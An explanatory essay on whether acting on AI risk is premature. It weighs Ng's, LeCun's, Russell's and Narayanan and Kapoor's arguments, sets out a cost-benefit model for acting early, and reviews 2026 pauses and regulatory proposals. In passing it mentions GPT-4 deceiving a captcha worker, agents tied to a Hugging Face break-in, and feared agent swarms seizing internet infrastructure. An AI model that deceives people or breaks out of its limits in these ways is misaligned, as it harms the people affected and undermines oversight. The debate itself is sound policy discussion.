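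Late in 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross one. It favours *perplexity* as the main measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and a lower value means better prediction. A loss of 0.54, for example, gives a perplexity of about 1.7, as if the model were choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens.

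Shared thresholds would make it harder for each company to choose one that suits it, but perplexity is a poor basis for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect improvements from a better harness.

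## Is it too early to act?

People who agree about which abilities are dangerous can still disagree about when to act. In 2023, LeCun called the debate on existential risk premature, and the same word comes up in arguments about safety laws and pauses. "Premature" can mean that the danger doesn't exist yet, that it exists but matters less than other problems, or that it may well come but nobody knows enough to prepare for it usefully. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, proof that dangerous systems are 20 years away wouldn't show that we could prepare for them in less than 20 years.

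### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made all three claims in a 2015 interview. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compares trying to stop AI from turning evil to trying to solve overpopulation on Mars. He says that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, that AI's effect on jobs is a bigger worry, and that he doesn't know how to work productively on something so distant. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he adds that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and that policymakers are already spending resources on "a phantom". Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

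Ng's technical reason for confidence was that almost all the value of AI at the time came from training on data that people had labelled, and labelled data was scarce. He hoped for a breakthrough in methods that need no labels, but said nobody could predict when it would come. Pretraining a language model is such a method, because the next word of the text serves as the label. Ng was right that nobody could predict the date, but that is also a reason to doubt his "hundreds of years".

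Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry depends on how long we need to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, and a defence took 30 years to build, we would have to start by 2039 at the latest. But nobody could know how long the defence would take, so we would start at once.

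Russell also thinks that Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He compares this work to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. In another of his analogies, which TIME retells, aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

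Russell's examples assume that we know what is coming, which his opponents deny. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and the aliens have announced their visit. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Russell hadn't made "a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask", since we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant AI systems.

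The objection that it is too early to act was strong in 2019. It is much weaker for agents now, because researchers can run thousands of them and see what goes wrong. It still applies to a superintelligence of unknown design, which Ng was joking about, because no such system exists yet.

### A turbojet in 1930

According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), LeCun told an audience in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, how to make one safe. He added that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and that engineers can't yet do the same for superintelligent AI because they have no good design to work on. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed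 thousands of passengers.

LeCun can still say that nobody has invented a machine that learns as well as a cat, but people have invented agents and put them to work. By his own analogy, the careful engineering of agents should be under way, which means better sandboxes, permissions and monitoring.

LeCun hasn't entirely followed his own advice to wait for a design, because he has already done safety research on a machine that doesn't exist yet. In the same interview, he says he has thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe. His proposal, which may or may not work, is to build in fixed objectives that limit everything the system can do.

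The turbojet also turned out well. Someone who chose asbestos as the example would draw a different lesson about waiting to see. Engineers could learn from air crashes because each crash was limited and left wreckage to examine. Trial and error suits AI as long as its early failures are also small and visible, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be. LeCun's last reassurance, that nobody has to build an unsafe machine, holds only if the builders notice the danger in time. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended.

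### The dawn of the Industrial Revolution

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about and prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, so they expect to be better able to prepare for later developments as those get closer.

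Writing in Jotwell, law professor Paul Ohm reads this as an argument that new safety laws against catastrophe would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. He notes that it applies only to laws Narayanan and Kapoor see as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They don't object to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs, and they favour research on AI risks and early warning systems. Ohm also thinks the burden of proof belongs with people who say AI will be unlike any earlier technology.

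Of the three analogies, this one leaves the most room for action, because the early industrialists had working machines. They could study why steam boilers burst, even though they couldn't have written rules for computers. The analogy therefore supports rules for the agents of 2026 and counts only against rules for systems that nobody can yet describe.

In 2023, more than a thousand people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are different, and calls them an "almost endless gold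 mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

Amodei has an interest in arguing that his company was right to keep going in 2023 and is right to slow down now. He probably also exaggerates the contrast, since GPT-4's excuse to the captcha worker was a small example of deception that researchers could have studied at the time. But he is right on his main point, that the lack of anything to study was once a good reason to wait and no longer applies to agents.

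### When acting early pays

Acting early pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of it that early action prevents, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose that *r* is 10%, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 2, with the last two in billions of dollars. If *p* is 1%, acting saves an expected 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1 billion but costs 2 billion, so waiting wins. If *p* is 5%, it saves 5 billion, so acting wins. The two are equal at *C* / (*r* × *L*), or 2%. Two people who both consider the harm very unlikely can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either of them making a mistake.

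This compares acting now with never acting, but we could also act later. Suppose a year of research would establish whether the danger is real, and that acting then would still prevent 8% of the harm. Someone who waits pays the 2 billion only if the danger is real, so the expected gain from waiting is *p* × (80 − 2), or 78*p*. The gain from acting now is 100*p* − 2. Acting now is better only if *p* is above about 9%, so at 5% waiting is better. This is a good argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of reducing uncertainty first. The argument fails if the research can't settle the matter within the year, or if the harm comes sooner.

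Whether it is too early also depends on the action. A study that costs a hundredth as much (0.02) and prevents a tenth as much harm (1%) is worth its cost whenever *p* is above 0.2%. So it can be too early for an expensive programme but not for a cheap one, which is consistent with Ng's tolerance of committees.

People who call action premature because they think the danger doesn't exist are disputing *p*, the probability of harm. Ng and LeCun put it close to zero for the near future, while Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess about future ability, but the loss, *L*, is far smaller than in extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone's estimate of *p* is reliable enough to base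 policy on.

People who say other problems matter more are mostly disputing *C*, the cost of acting, which includes whatever else the money and attention could have achieved. Ng's complaint about the phantom and Hanna's about harms that poor people suffer now are both of this kind.

Hanson and Ohm raise doubts about *r*. If a law aims at the wrong target, *r* is near zero, and even a very large *L* won't justify the law. People who want to slow down also disagree about *r*. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, a short delay may achieve almost nothing while a long one achieves a great deal, so someone could consistently oppose a short delay and support a long one.

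### What rules might cost

LeCun's main objection to early regulation concerns *C*. In 2023 he warned that such regulation would strengthen the largest companies and stifle competition, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He blamed the demand for rules on leading companies' "superiority complex", the belief that only they can be trusted to develop AI safely. His employer, Meta, was giving its models away at the time, and rules against that would have hurt the company.

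The fear is reasonable whatever Meta's motives were. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but a company with revenue of $10 million couldn't afford it. Amodei's recent proposal partly addresses this, because his law would apply only to companies at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But a small company would still face the full cost as it caught up, which would leave the companies already at the frontier with less competition.

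Acting early could also mean losing ground to China. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that because AI isn't normal, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up. People who reject the "normal technology" view can therefore oppose a slowdown as easily as support one.

ChinaTalk's December analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, suggests that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on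 computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Nobody has tried these policies, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who think alarm is premature often cite GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released those versions in stages, ending with the largest that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted in MIT Technology Review that "all the fanfare was warranted."

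GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, so the alarm was too strong as a forecast about that model. The decision to delay its release looks better, because the delay lasted nine months and had few drawbacks, and OpenAI ended it when the evidence came in. The company also said that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more coherent, and it did. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

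Stable Diffusion is an example of how such a plan can fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered the image generator only through a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later. That was far too little time to research the model's social effects, which usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

Predictions of what AI couldn't do have mostly held up worse. LeCun's 2023 claim that language models couldn't plan lasted until the rhyming experiment two years later, and Smith's assurance that chatbots only talk lasted about as long. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a half-joking post from that year in which LeCun put any risk of an AI takeover at least a few decades away. He may still be right about the timing. But he also wrote that a takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and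 no regard for safety, and in 2026 he called the sandboxes in that year's incidents "horribly designed".

Cautious extrapolation has also fallen short. METR found in 2025 that time horizons doubled every seven months, and GPT-5's was about three hours that August. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected

3 × 2^(15/7) ≈ 13 hours

by November 2026, when METR put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. That last figure rests partly on estimated task lengths, but the gap is wide. Russell, who is on the worried side, thought in 2025 that chatbots might have reached a plateau.

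People worried about AI have also made wrong predictions, mostly about its effects on the world. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Deepfakes also affected the 2024 elections less than people had feared. Other forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Taylor describes a 2023 survey of 119 chief executives in which 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, a period that runs to 2033.

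These well-known cases are not a fair sample, but people seem to have underestimated what models would be able to do and overestimated how quickly that would change hospitals and elections. The slow effects are reassuring where a new ability has to pass through institutions before it matters. They are much less reassuring for hacking, because the hacker in NorForge's case needed only a list of targets and about $5,000.

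### Pauses and proposals in 2026

By August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies were slowing down without having agreed to. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers line up behind a safety car, except that no rule required the companies to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them.

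In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost". The same month, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate the pace of development and then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators and has begun working with them. A voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps to the industry, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

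*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for a law requiring companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. Authorities could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, so that researchers had time to find out how it behaves.

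Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work, and it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out its own 14-day waiting period, which is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law.

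Six weeks is a short time even at the current pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic's smaller research projects are also continuing. The delay is evidence that a leading company can wait without serious harm to itself, but it is weaker evidence that waiting six weeks makes anyone much safer.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Any company that acts alone faces this difficulty, since it bears all of *C* while *r* depends partly on what other companies do.

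LeCun's suspicion of large companies that ask for rules applies to Anthropic too. It had listed its shares 11 days earlier and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it can afford more auditors than almost anyone. But the law Amodei describes would also let a regulator stop Anthropic's training runs, which is a large concession to make for protection from small competitors.

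Amodei still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replied on 1 December that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.
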